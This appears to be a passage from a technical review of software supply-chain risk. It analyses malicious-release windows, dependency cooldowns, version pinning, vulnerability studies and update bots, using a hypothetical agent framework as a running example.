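According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC on March 24, 2026. A project that installs once a day, at a random time, would have had a 46 in 1,440 chance, or about 3%, of installing one of them. Daily installation is a reasonable assumption, since *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 56.2% of Dependabot's update-check settings are daily. The chance would be about 13% and 17% for the windows of roughly three and four hours that Datadog Security Labs reports for two npm attacks, and 100% for any malicious release that stays available for a full day.

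Multiplying each p by this chance combines the two formulas. For 60 packages at 0.1% each, with every window lasting 46 minutes, the yearly risk for one person who installs once a day falls from 5.8% to about 0.2%. A company's risk is higher because one infected laptop may be enough for the attacker. If a hundred developers each install once a day at independent random times, the chance that at least one of them hits a 46-minute window is 96%, which brings the company's yearly risk to 5.6%.

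Real installs also cluster in time. The LiteLLM window fell in the late morning in central Europe and before dawn in California, so a developer's risk that day depended a good deal on where they lived. A build scheduled for 03:00 UTC would have missed it.

### What a waiting period buys and costs

A waiting period longer than the window removes this risk, provided somebody finds the malicious release before the wait ends. A one-hour wait would have been enough for LiteLLM, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a tally in which eight of ten attacks had windows of under a week. But *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait rely on someone else to discover the attack. If everybody waited and nobody inspected new releases in the meantime, the windows would grow.

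Waiting to update also delays fixes, so unless security fixes are exempt, a seven-day wait adds seven days of exposure to each known vulnerability. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) cites a finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones.

Both sides fit into one comparison. Let a be the number of malicious releases per year in the tree, s the share of them that waiting avoids, v the number of fixes per year that waiting delays, d the extra days for each, and h the chance per day that someone exploits an unfixed vulnerability. If a successful attack does the same damage either way, waiting is the better choice when:

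a × s > v × d × h

If a malicious release does ten times the damage, the left side is multiplied by ten. A larger dependency tree increases the risk but has little effect on which policy is better, because doubling the number of packages roughly doubles both a and v.

The blog post *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* fills in a model of this kind for a typical Python service and comes out against waiting. It assumes 25 vulnerability disclosures and 0.1 malicious releases a year, weekly routine updates, and security fixes that otherwise go in within a day. For the time a malicious release goes undetected, it assumes a mixture: half are found after half a day on average, 30% after three days and 20% after 60 days. The results include these:

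| Waiting period | Days of exposure to known vulnerabilities per year, summed over all of them | Chance of adopting a given malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 34.1% |
| 1 day | 25 | 31.3% |
| 7 days | 175 | 20.7% |
| 14 days | 350 | 16.1% |
| 30 days | 750 | 12.1% |

Waiting eight days before updating adds 175 vulnerability-days (days of exposure to a known vulnerability) a year and prevents one compromise every 69 years. By the post's estimate, the wait is worthwhile only if one compromise does at least as much harm as about 12,000 vulnerability-days, and for most teams it would do far less.

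I̶t is less clear than it sounds.

Waiting to update breaks even when each unfixed vulnerability has a 1 in 12,000 chance per day of leading to an attack as bad as one from a malicious release. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit in any particular program, so the true chance could easily be lower, which would make waiting the safer choice. The result also depends heavily on the fifth of malicious releases assumed to stay hidden for 60 days on average. They account for 17.5 points of the 19.6% chance that a malicious release is still undetected after eight days. According to the post, these inputs are "priors, not measurements", and the 12,000 is reliable to about one significant figure.

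Exempting security fixes from the wait changes the result more than any of these numbers, because v drops to nearly zero. Dependabot exempts them by default, but this doesn't help if the installer has its own waiting period. In the post's example, uv was set to hide new releases, so when told to install version 46.0.7 or later of the package cryptography, it reported that only versions up to 46.0.6 were available. The developer can exempt a package by name, but only manually. Without any exemption, a one-day wait is the only one in the post's model that doesn't delay fixes, since they take a day to install anyway.

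The inputs to the two formulas and the post's model have very different standing:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk per package or account | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Time the LiteLLM releases were available | 46 minutes | Measured by FutureSearch |
| Fresh installs | One a day, at a random time | Assumed; daily bot checks are common |
| Malicious releases and vulnerabilities in one tree | 0.1 and 25 a year | The post's guesses |
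| Time to detection | Mixture averaging about 13 days | The post's guess |

### Update strategies against advanced attackers

For known vulnerabilities, data on past attacks can replace some of the guesses. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) draws on more than 500 reports on 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. The reports describe 352 campaigns between 2008 and 2020. Of these, 162 exploited at least one software vulnerability, and 119 of the 162 used only vulnerabilities that were already public.

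The researchers then replayed the campaigns against imaginary companies running five products on Windows: Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader, Adobe Air, Flash Player and the Java runtime. For each month they compared the versions a company would have had installed with the versions each campaign could exploit. A campaign counted as a success if the two matched in any month after it began. Each company followed one of four strategies:

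- Immediate: install every new version on release.
- Planned: install every new version, but one, three or seven months late, to leave time for testing.
- Reactive: update only after a public database lists a vulnerability in the installed version, with the same delays.
- Informed reactive: the same, but starting when someone reserves an entry for the vulnerability, before the details are public. This stands for a company that pays for early information.

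| Strategy | Delay | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 360 | 22.2–58.3% |
| Planned | 1 month | 357 | 58.3–63.9% |
| Reactive | 1 month | 44 | 61.1–66.7% |
| Planned | 3 months | 350 | 72.2–75.0% |
| Reactive | 3 months | 44 | 73.6–76.4% |
| Planned | 7 months | 337 | 86.1–87.5% |
| Reactive | 7 months | 44 | 84.7–86.1% |

The ranges arise because most reports give only the month of an attack. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the lower figure applies if the update came first, and the higher figure applies if the attack did. Paying for early information made almost no difference.

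With a one-month delay, the reactive company did about as well as the planned one while installing only 12% as many updates. The two strategies had the same outcome in an estimated 90% to 99% of campaigns, which is stronger evidence that they perform similarly than overlapping error ranges would be. Speed mattered much more than the number of updates. Increasing the delay from one month to seven raised the share of campaigns that succeeded from about 60% to about 86% under either strategy.

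In a short follow-up, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, Massacci and Di Tizio (2023) conclude that rushing to update is rational only for disclosed vulnerabilities. They also say that software updates are not the answer to improving security. The data support the advice about disclosed vulnerabilities better than this broader claim, because in the favorable ordering an immediate updater stopped almost four in five campaigns.

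The results don't settle whether an agent developer should wait a week before updating. The figure for a delay of less than a month lies somewhere between 22.2% and 58.3%, but the data are monthly, so they can't narrow that range. The products studied are desktop programs. The percentages rest on only about 70 campaigns and describe companies that such a group has already chosen to attack. Di Tizio and colleagues also assume that every campaign continued until 2020, which makes slow updaters look worse.

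They also treat every update as harmless. Including malicious releases would favor the reactive strategy, because a company that installs 44 versions instead of 357 has about an eighth as many chances to install a bad one. Dependabot offers roughly this choice with its security updates and version updates. However, the reactive strategy can delay fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, links version updates to faster adoption of fixed releases, because a fix can be available for some time before the advisory appears.

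### When pinning backfires

Pinning is another way to avoid new releases, and He and colleagues tested its effect on whole dependency trees. They used npm's resolver to rebuild the trees of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They built each tree twice, once with its real constraints and once with all direct dependencies pinned. They then counted the floating links, which are requirements anywhere in the tree that would let in a new release automatically.

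Pinning reduced the number of floating links in a dependency tree surprisingly little, from a median of 65 to 60 and a mean of 432 to 428. Most links are between third-party packages, and a project's own pins don't control those links. The mean number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities also rose, from 2.1 to 2.7.

A regression, which adjusted for fixed differences between projects and dates, showed how the effect changes with size:

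Change in ln(floating links + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(packages in the tree)

In this model, pinning is associated with about 17% fewer floating links for a tree of 50 packages and about 9% fewer for a tree of 155. He and colleagues estimate that the benefit disappears at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients give 482). At 1,000 packages, pinning is associated with about 6% more floating links. About 26% of the GitHub projects were above the crossover point.

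The increase occurs because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. If Courier were a JavaScript framework, and the newest modelclient and vectorstore both accepted schema 2, npm would install one shared copy. If Courier's maintainers then pinned modelclient to an old version that needs schema 1, npm would install both versions of schema. Schema 1 depends on two small packages that its maintainers later dropped, each under a floating constraint, so the pin would remove one floating link and add two.

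Some of the simulation's assumptions bias it against pinning. He and colleagues pinned each dependency to the oldest version its constraint allowed, whereas a developer would more likely pin the version already in use. They also assumed that nobody changed the pins for a year. The number of floating links is also an imperfect measure of risk. Two version ranges of schema count as two links, but the same maintainers publish both, so only the two extra packages add new terms to the count model. He and colleagues also treat every package as equally likely to be attacked, although attackers may prefer popular or poorly guarded ones.

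The paper advises application developers to commit a lock file. For the ecosystem as a whole, it simulates a small group of maintainers who pin their dependencies, review every update immediately and never miss an attack. The simulated attacker picks one of the 1,000 packages whose compromise would reach the most downloads. With no defense, an average attack reaches 1.93% of npm downloads.

| Packages whose maintainers pin and review | Reduction when they pin direct dependencies only | Reduction when they pin the whole tree beneath them |
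|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

Pinning the whole tree would require changing npm so that a package could pass its lock file on to its users. The assumption of perfect and instant review is optimistic, so the percentages are best read as upper limits. Still, a hundred carefully chosen packages are a tiny share of the 1.6 million in the simulated network.

### Pinning in Python

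A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so the duplication behind npm's crossover can't occur. Conflicting pins make the install fail instead. He et al. expect pinning in such ecosystems to reduce exposure to malicious releases slightly, without the reversal, and to cause more version conflicts. They argue this without having run a Python simulation. Pinning could still increase exposure slightly in individual cases, because an old version may bring in a package that newer versions no longer need.

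Pinning only direct dependencies still gives limited protection. If each package has a 0.1% risk, pinning all three of Courier's direct dependencies lowers the yearly chance of a malicious release entering through a fresh install from 0.7% to 0.4%. A lock file lowers it to zero until the next refresh, as long as the locked versions are clean.

Pinning direct dependencies may help more in AI software than in npm, because a project's own pins would cover a larger share of its dependency tree. Cesarano and Monperrus found about 2.5 transitive packages per direct dependency in their 48 AI projects, compared with about 14 in He and colleagues' median GitHub project.

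Collective pinning applies less well to Python agent frameworks. If two frameworks each published exact versions for all their direct and indirect dependencies, they would probably require different versions of shared packages such as pydantic, and a Python environment, unlike npm, can't hold both.

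## Studies linking dependency count to known vulnerabilities

A shorter list of dependencies reduces exposure to known vulnerabilities only if longer lists tend to contain more of them. The closest evidence for agent frameworks comes from the code repositories of language models, which hold code for building models rather than running agents. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined 52 of these repositories, including those of StarCoder, Qwen and ChatGLM.

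### Language-model repositories

Liu and colleagues read each repository's import statements and requirements list, then looked up the packages in a vulnerability database run by Snyk, a security company. They report results for 33 repositories with a requirements list, though elsewhere in the paper the number is 30. The lists averaged 11.9 entries. In 25 of the 33 (75.8%), at least one entry allowed a version with a known vulnerability.

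Of all the entries, 23.2% allowed a vulnerable version. The share was 19.8% for exact pins and 28.5% for ranges. This doesn't show that pinning is safer, because Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. Courier's entry for modelclient, 2.0 or later, would count as vulnerable if version 2.1 had a flaw, even though a fresh install would pick 2.6.

The choice of packages seems to have mattered a good deal, and a dependency count doesn't reflect it because it weights every package equally. Transformers, a popular library for loading and running models, had a known vulnerability in 18 of the 22 versions that the lists specified. It alone could account for up to 18 of the 25 affected repositories. Across all the packages in the study, Liu and colleagues found 890 reported vulnerabilities, and 71% of them were in three packages, TensorFlow (for machine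 learning), Django (for websites) and Ansible (for managing servers).

The most common type of vulnerability, with 262 cases, was denial of service, which lets an attacker crash a program or make it unresponsive. Errors in reading or writing memory were also common. Only 29 vulnerabilities allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, but nine of those had the highest severity rating, compared with one of the 262 denial-of-service flaws.

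Liu and colleagues tested one correlation, between how many of the repositories used a package and how many vulnerabilities that package had. It was weakly positive (0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and not statistically significant. They did not test whether repositories with longer requirements lists had more vulnerable entries.

In the same study, half of the vulnerabilities had been in a package for more than 56 months before disclosure. Package maintainers had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. When the language-model repositories adopted the fixed versions, the median delay was 11 days and the longest was 502. But only nine of the 52 repositories had merged any vulnerability-related change, so the 11-day median comes from a small and probably careful minority.

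### Flaws in a framework's own code

A framework can also have vulnerabilities in its own code, which removing dependencies would not fix. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) that were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language-model software. Of these, 226 concerned packages whose main purpose is to run or coordinate language models, including agent frameworks.

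Most of the flaws were of familiar kinds. Code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run their code, appeared 24 times. Command injection appeared 22 times, as did unsafe deserialization, in which loading stored data can run hidden code. Of the 162 advisories for PyPI packages, 30 had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected the data, so users could not have fixed those flaws by updating.

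Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories into the risk categories of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and placed 44 under "supply chain". That category also covers compromised models, data and tools, and one of their examples is a flaw in the code of spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. The result therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the vulnerabilities came from dependencies. The researchers didn't count the dependencies of any package, so their results can't show whether packages with more dependencies had more flaws.

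### A comparison from construction software

*What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026) covers a larger sample of 904 GitHub repositories of construction-industry software, from building-design tools to programs that check whether workers are wearing hard hats. The scanner got usable results for only 494. Of these, 395 (80%) had at least one dependency with a published vulnerability, similar to the share for language-model repositories. The median affected repository had 50 distinct vulnerabilities.

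Among the 263 repositories with a lock file, the share was 96.2%, which implies roughly 60% for the others. A lock file also lists transitive packages, so a scanner has more to find, and a project that documents its dependencies fully can look worse than one that leaves most of them out. The two groups also used different package registries, and Tamanna and Uddin don't attribute the whole gap to better records.

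Tamanna and Uddin adjusted for the number of packages when they studied maintenance practices, but they report no estimate for the number itself. They do report an odds ratio for update bots. The odds are the number of affected repositories divided by the number of unaffected ones, or about 4 to 1 for the whole sample. Repositories with an update bot configured had odds 0.037 times those of similar repositories without one. This difference is large, but it is based on 16 repositories, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.351. Maintainers who set up a bot may also be more attentive in other ways. Tamanna and Uddin recommend SBOMs but did not test whether projects that have them contain fewer vulnerabilities.

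### Direct and transitive packages

In a 2019 study of the whole npm registry, Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of packages depended on code with a publicly known vulnerability, according to *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021). That figure doesn't show whether packages with more dependencies were more exposed.

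Zerouali and colleagues got a similar figure for npm, 42.1%, and then separated direct from transitive dependencies. They also examined 24,593 GitHub projects that used packages from npm or from RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. For each project, they worked out which versions an installer would have chosen on January 12, 2020. Dividing their totals by the number of projects gives these averages:

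| Registry and type of dependency | Dependencies per project | Vulnerable dependencies per project | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm, direct | 10.6 | 0.9 | 8.1% |
| npm, transitive | 191 | 6.2 | 3.2% |
| RubyGems, direct | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10.9% |
| RubyGems, transitive | 41.6 | 4.4 | 10.5% |

In npm, a direct dependency was about two and a half times as likely to be vulnerable as a transitive one. But projects had so many more transitive dependencies that these made up 88% of the vulnerable ones. In RubyGems, transitive dependencies made up 81%. A project's list of direct dependencies therefore leaves out most of its vulnerable packages. The list might still help predict how many there are, but Zerouali and colleagues did not report a correlation that would show whether it does.

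In a study by Zerouali and colleagues, 50 packages accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities found in the dependencies of npm packages. Two projects with the same number of dependencies could therefore differ greatly in exposure, depending on whether their dependency trees included any of those 50.

### How strong is the association?

Zerouali and colleagues report that Gkortzis and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of dependencies and the number of vulnerabilities in 1,244 open-source Java projects. Of the studies discussed here, this one best supports the idea that more dependencies go with more vulnerabilities. However, Gkortzis and colleagues used automated source-code analysis, which flags potential vulnerabilities and is a looser measure than counting published ones. They found more potential vulnerabilities in larger projects, a result that *The Used, the Bloated,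 and the Vulnerable* (2021) also cites. Larger projects are likely to use more packages, so project size could explain part of the correlation.

Later work took some account of size by comparing the amount of borrowed code with the amount a project's own developers had written. Massacci and Pashchenko introduced this measure, called technical leverage, in a study of Java libraries. Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage*, then applied it to 14,042 releases of 142 popular npm libraries:

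Technical leverage = lines of code in direct dependencies / lines of the library's own code

The study split the libraries into two groups at 10,000 lines of their own code, then split each group at its median leverage. A release counted as vulnerable if its own code or a direct dependency had a reported vulnerability.

| Library's own code | Leverage | Vulnerable releases | Other releases | Share vulnerable |
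|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | Above 2.5 | 3,212 | 1,918 | 63% |
| Under 10,000 lines | 2.5 or less | 1,456 | 3,588 | 29% |
| 10,000 lines or more | Above 0.034 | 1,251 | 692 | 64% |
| 10,000 lines or more | 0.034 or less | 368 | 1,557 | 19% |

The odds ratio is about 4 for the smaller npm libraries and 7.6 for the larger ones. Massacci and Pashchenko found a ratio of 1.6 for smaller Java libraries, so the association appears much stronger in npm. When Samaana and colleagues added one level of transitive dependencies, the npm ratios rose to 6.7 for the smaller libraries and 21 for the larger ones.

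Samaana and colleagues overstate the first result by describing it as four times the chance of being vulnerable. Four is the odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability when the outcome is common, and 63% is only a little more than twice 29%. The sample of 14,042 releases is also less informative than its size suggests, because each library contributed about 100 releases on average, and successive releases of a library often have the same dependencies.

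Leverage also differs from a count of dependencies. Suppose Courier has 5,000 lines of its own code and its three direct dependencies have 15,000 lines in total. Its leverage is 3, above the median for smaller libraries. If its maintainers wrote another 5,000 lines, its leverage would fall to 1.5 without any change in the dependencies. Replacing one large package with five small ones could also lower the leverage, while raising the number of direct dependencies from three to seven.

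### Age and attention

A project can accumulate known vulnerabilities as it ages, even if its requirements list stays the same. Zerouali and colleagues checked each project's direct dependencies as of its last code change and again as of January 2020. The share of projects with a publicly known vulnerability in a direct dependency rose from 22.1% to 47% for npm and from 33.9% to 54% for RubyGems. The projects had added no dependencies in between, but researchers had disclosed more flaws, and some projects' version constraints excluded the fixed releases. If older projects also have longer lists, a simple correlation between list length and vulnerabilities would mix the effects of age and dependency count.

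Attention from security researchers can change the figures even faster. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, written by Costa for the vulnerability database vendor Safety, analyzed the advisories that GitHub had reviewed for PyPI packages in the first half of 2026. PraisonAI, an agent framework, had 120 advisories across its three packages, whereas LangChain and its related packages had six. Thirty-eight of PraisonAI's advisories appeared on June 18 alone.

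Costa attributes these numbers to a systematic audit of PraisonAI's code, and the bursts of advisories fit that explanation well. The numbers therefore don't necessarily mean that PraisonAI is 20 times as risky as LangChain. The flaws were real, and 83% were rated high or critical, but all 120 advisories list a fixed version. A user who updated afterwards may well have been safer than before the audit, even though the advisory count had risen sharply.

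Popular projects probably get more of this attention. Among the language-model repositories, the number of merged vulnerability-related changes had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of GitHub stars. Only nine repositories had any such changes, so one or two famous ones could produce most of that correlation, but it is consistent with Zahan and colleagues' suspicion that popularity drives reported flaws in npm and PyPI packages. Popular projects may also have more features, and hence more dependencies, so dependency and vulnerability counts could rise together even if the extra packages added little risk.

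### Vulnerable packages that matter less

A raw count can also include packages that never reach the finished program. Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues (2018), in *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies*, developed a more careful way of counting with the software company SAP. They tried it on 10,905 versions of the 200 open-source Java libraries that SAP used most. Their method has four main steps:

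1. Match vulnerabilities by code. A database may list a flaw under a whole project when only one of its packages contains the faulty code, so the researchers looked for that code in each package.
2. Remove packages that developers use only for work such as testing and don't ship with the finished software.
3. Group packages that the same project maintains, since updating one often updates the others.
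4. Identify packages whose maintainers appear to have stopped releasing new versions, because a fix may never come.

The second step reduced the number of vulnerable dependencies from 10,656 to 8,360, or by about a fifth. Grouping then changed who appeared to be responsible for them:

| Vulnerable dependencies in shipped software | Direct | Transitive | Share direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grouping | 3,078 | 5,282 | 37% |
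| After grouping | 6,879 | 1,481 | 82% |

Grouping shows that many vulnerable packages that seemed beyond the developers' control came from the same projects as their direct dependencies, so the developers could often fix them by updating a package they had chosen themselves. The total stays at 8,360, so grouping doesn't make the software safer. Splitting one project into many packages, as Microsoft does with Agent Framework, may also partly explain the large share of transitive packages in Zerouali and colleagues' results.

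Leaving out test packages makes sense when studying known vulnerabilities, because an attacker usually can't reach a flaw in code that isn't part of the running program. It would be a mistake when studying malicious releases, because they can do harm as soon as the tests start.

Even a package that ships may contain a vulnerable function that the program never calls. If htmlparse has a flaw in how it handles an old document format, and webfetch uses it only for ordinary web pages, an attacker may have no way to reach that flaw through Courier. Security researchers call a flaw reachable if the program can run the faulty code. Zerouali and colleagues cite a study by Zapata and colleagues, who examined 60 JavaScript packages function by function and found that many of the projects with outdated dependencies did not use the vulnerable functions. Pashchenko and colleagues' method does not test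 for this, so even their lower count may overstate the risk.

Reachability may be harder to judge in an agent program, because a language model decides which tools to run and with what inputs. Shifat and colleagues describe advisories in which an attacker's text influenced the inputs the model chose for a tool, and the program then passed those inputs to a component that executed them. A developer who checks only the functions their own code calls directly could miss such a path. The large counts of vulnerable dependencies described here were all made without testing whether the program can run the faulty code.

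### Replacing a package with home-made code

Developers who remove a dependency often still need what it did. If Courier's maintainers replaced htmlparse with their own parser, a scanner would have one fewer package to check. Their parser might contain the same kind of flaw, but a scanner that looks up package versions wouldn't find it unless someone published an advisory for Courier.

Samaana and colleagues' figures suggest that this trade-off is real. Among the larger npm libraries, low-leverage releases had 1,620 reported vulnerabilities in their own code, compared with 483 for about the same number of high-leverage releases. The comparison doesn't show that writing more code caused the additional flaws, and one flaw can be counted many times if it persists across releases. The high-leverage releases also had 7,781 reported vulnerabilities in their dependencies, so their total was still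 much higher.

The published figures probably understate the flaws in home-made code, since few outsiders look for bugs in one framework's private parser. When people did look at PraisonAI, they found many. Removing an unused package avoids this problem because no new code has to replace it. Replacing a package has a clearer benefit when a few simple lines can do the job than when the new code has to parse untrusted files or web pages, where mistakes can be dangerous.

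### The limits of 20 and 50

None of these studies isolates how the number of direct dependencies affects known vulnerabilities in agent frameworks. Gkortzis and colleagues report a strong correlation, but they studied Java projects, and project size may explain part of it. Samaana and colleagues measured lines of borrowed code, and Tamanna and Uddin used the number of packages only as a control. Liu and colleagues studied the software most similar to agent frameworks but did not compare long dependency lists with short ones.

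The studies also don't support LibVulnWatch's cut-offs at 20 and 50 direct dependencies. None of them tested either number or looked for a sudden rise in vulnerabilities around it. The language-model repositories listed about 12 dependencies on average, well inside the range that LibVulnWatch treats as low risk, but three quarters of the repositories still allowed a vulnerable version. If each added package adds a small risk, as in the count formula, exposure rises gradually, and a framework with 21 direct dependencies should be only slightly more exposed than a similar one with 19.

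## Studies of automatic updates and the time taken to fix vulnerabilities

Most of the delay in removing a known vulnerability occurs after a fix is available. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) followed 458 vulnerabilities in npm packages and 201,027 other packages that had installed a vulnerable version. Maintainers of the vulnerable packages published a fix 1.17 days after disclosure on average, because they usually hear about flaws privately and prepare the fix before the flaw becomes public. Dependent packages took another 192.5 days on average to adopt the fix.

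The median delay in adopting a fix was zero days, probably because many version constraints already allowed the fixed release. But 74,909 packages (37%) still hadn't adopted a fix when the data ended in January 2020. Automation could help these packages, provided someone still maintains them.

### Measuring the delay

Release dates alone don't measure this delay well, because a floating constraint can resolve to a version released after the project published its requirements. Version 2.4.3 of Express, a JavaScript web framework, came out in July 2011 and accepts any version of the package qs from 0.0.6 up. An installer following that constraint in May 2024 would have picked qs 6.12.0, published that month. Subtracting the qs release date from the Express release date gives an update time of minus 4,680 days.

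Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, avoided this problem by dividing the life of each dependency into intervals. A new interval starts whenever either package publishes a release, and the researchers work out which version an installer would have chosen at that time. They studied npm, PyPI and Cargo, the registry for the Rust language, and defined two measures:

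- Time out of date is the number of days on which the chosen version was not the newest one available.
- Post-fix exposure time is the number of days on which the chosen version was vulnerable although a fixed version existed.

Both measures add up the days over a package's whole life and average them across its direct dependencies.

Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, use the same intervals and illustrate both measures with an example. Hexo, a blogging tool, depends on moment, a package for handling dates. Version 3.1.1 of Hexo accepted moment versions from 2.10.3 up to, but not including, 2.11.

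| Period | Moment version chosen | Newest moment version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2015 to January 2, 2016 | 2.10.6 | 2.10.6 | Up to date |
| January 2 to February 3, 2016 | 2.10.6 | 2.11.0, then 2.11.1 | Out of date |
| February 3 to February 28, 2016 | 2.10.6 | 2.11.2, with a fix | Out of date and exposed |
| From February 28, 2016 (Hexo 3.2.0) | 2.11.2 | 2.11.2 | Up to date |

The dependency was out of date for 57 days and exposed for 25. If Hexo had ten direct dependencies and the other nine stayed current, its averages for this period would be 5.7 and 2.5 days. Hexo's constraint was floating, but it excluded the 2.11 series, in which the fix was released. The exposure ended only when Hexo's maintainers changed the constraint.

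The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper would count all 57 days as exposure, because it checks whether a version is outdated and vulnerable but not whether a fix had been released. If the researchers ran it in that form, some of the exposure times below are too long.

| Registry | Packages with dependencies | Mean time out of date | Packages with some exposure | Their mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
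| npm | 1,366,592 | 582 days | 219,310 | 962 days |
| PyPI | 128,979 | 109 days | 4,930 | 436 days |
| Cargo | 9,690 | 166 days | 313 | 366 days |

Mean exposure is longer than mean time out of date because it excludes packages with no exposure. Counting those packages as zero lowers the mean to about 154 days for npm, 17 for PyPI and 12 for Cargo. These are lifetime totals, so they don't measure how long a typical fix takes to arrive. They also make Cargo look better because it is the youngest of the three registries and its packages have had less time to accumulate exposure.

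Rahman and colleagues conclude that time out of date can be used as a proxy for exposure time, because the two have a correlation of 0.7 by two methods and 0.5 by a third. Some of that correlation comes from how exposure is measured, since a package can count as exposed only while it is out of date. Keeping packages current therefore removes exposure by this measure, but a project can be out of date for years without using a vulnerable version.

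### Which constraints let fixes through

The 2025 study compared types of version constraint. It began with 163,207 active packages at least two years old, then ran a statistical model on the 1,000 highest-ranked packages in each registry, which together had 16,094 dependencies. The model's hazard ratios compare the rate at which dependencies become outdated or vulnerable under one type of constraint with the rate for pinned dependencies. A ratio of 0.5 means half the rate.

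| Constraint | Example | Becoming outdated | Becoming vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | Exactly 1.4.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Floating-patch | ~1.4.2 (below 1.5) | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Floating-minor | ^1.4.2 (below 2.0) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Floating-major | 1.4.2 or later | 0.01 | No cases |
| Fixed range | Lower and upper limits both written out | 0.62 | 2.69 |

The results for outdated versions are what one would expect, since looser constraints let in more new releases. The results for vulnerable versions are odder. Floating-minor constraints did better than pins, while floating-patch constraints did worse. (The paper's conclusion calls floating-minor the most likely to lead to vulnerable dependencies, but its own results and abstract show the reverse.)

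Rahman and colleagues suggest that floating-patch did badly because maintainers often fix only one major version. They found 4,219 vulnerabilities that affected several major versions of a package but were fixed in only one. For example, the maintainers of the npm package dset fixed a flaw in version 3.1.2 but not in the 0, 1 or 2 series, so a project that accepts only dset 2 stays vulnerable. This explains why floating-patch might help little, but not why it would do 48% worse than pinning, which lets in no fixes. More likely, projects using the two kinds of constraint differ in other ways, such as which packages they depend on.

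The figure for fixed ranges is especially doubtful for Python. In npm, `^1.4.2` counts as floating-minor because the caret implies the upper limit. Courier's entry for webfetch, version 1.4 or later but below 2.0, allows almost the same range of versions but counts as a fixed range because it states both limits. Fixed ranges make up 29% of the requirements in PyPI and 0.15% in npm, while floating-minor makes up 0.1% in PyPI and 67% in npm. The model has no variable for the registry, so comparing these two types largely means comparing Python with other languages.

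In the PyPI data alone, ranges were associated with fewer vulnerable dependencies than pins. Pinned entries made up 29% of requirements but 66% of vulnerable dependencies, whereas fixed ranges made up 29% of requirements and 23% of vulnerable dependencies. Open-ended constraints made up 33% of requirements and almost none of the vulnerable dependencies. These figures are more relevant to a Python agent framework than the pooled hazard ratios, although they don't adjust for differences between projects.

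The figure for open-ended constraints is near zero because the study assumes a fresh install in every interval, which nearly always selects the newest version. In practice, an installation that nobody updates keeps running the old version, whatever its constraint allows. The researchers recommend using floating constraints together with lock files. But a lock file brings back the delay until someone refreshes it, so teams that use one get the low exposure of floating constraints only if they refresh it often.

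The 2025 study also counted 23,429 cases in which a vulnerable dependency became safe, and in all but 51 of them the maintainers had changed the constraint. These figures may understate the benefit of floating constraints because they leave out fixes that the constraints let in on the day of release. Rahman and colleagues call a dependency vulnerable only once a fix exists, so a dependency that receives the fix that day never counts as vulnerable.

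Jafari and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about restrictive constraints in npm. More than 30% of fixes came out in minor or major releases, so a project that accepts only patch releases would miss them. The researchers also trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a package would adopt a fix quickly (within 48 hours) or slowly (after more than 14 days). The model used nine features, including a package's age, how often it publishes releases, how many dependencies it has and how strictly it limits updates.

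The model scored 0.85 on a standard measure of prediction, meaning it would rank a fast package and a slow one correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most useful feature was a restrictive update policy, which led the model to predict slower adoption. Older packages and those that seldom published releases were also slower. Having more dependencies had only a modest effect.

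The model is more useful for choosing between packages than for estimating how many days loosening constraints would save. Careful maintainers may choose looser constraints and also respond faster for other reasons, so the model could predict delays well without showing what a change in constraints would do. Constraints do cause some of the delay, though, because a constraint that excludes a fix delays its adoption.

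### What update bots have achieved

An update bot can propose a fix that a version constraint excludes, but a person or program still has to accept it. In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied automated pull requests, including those from Greenkeeper, an early npm bot that has since shut down. As Tanaka and colleagues recount, projects that used these pull requests updated dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools, but developers merged only about a third of them. Developers worried mainly about breaking changes, the work of migrating to a new version, and not understanding what an update would do.

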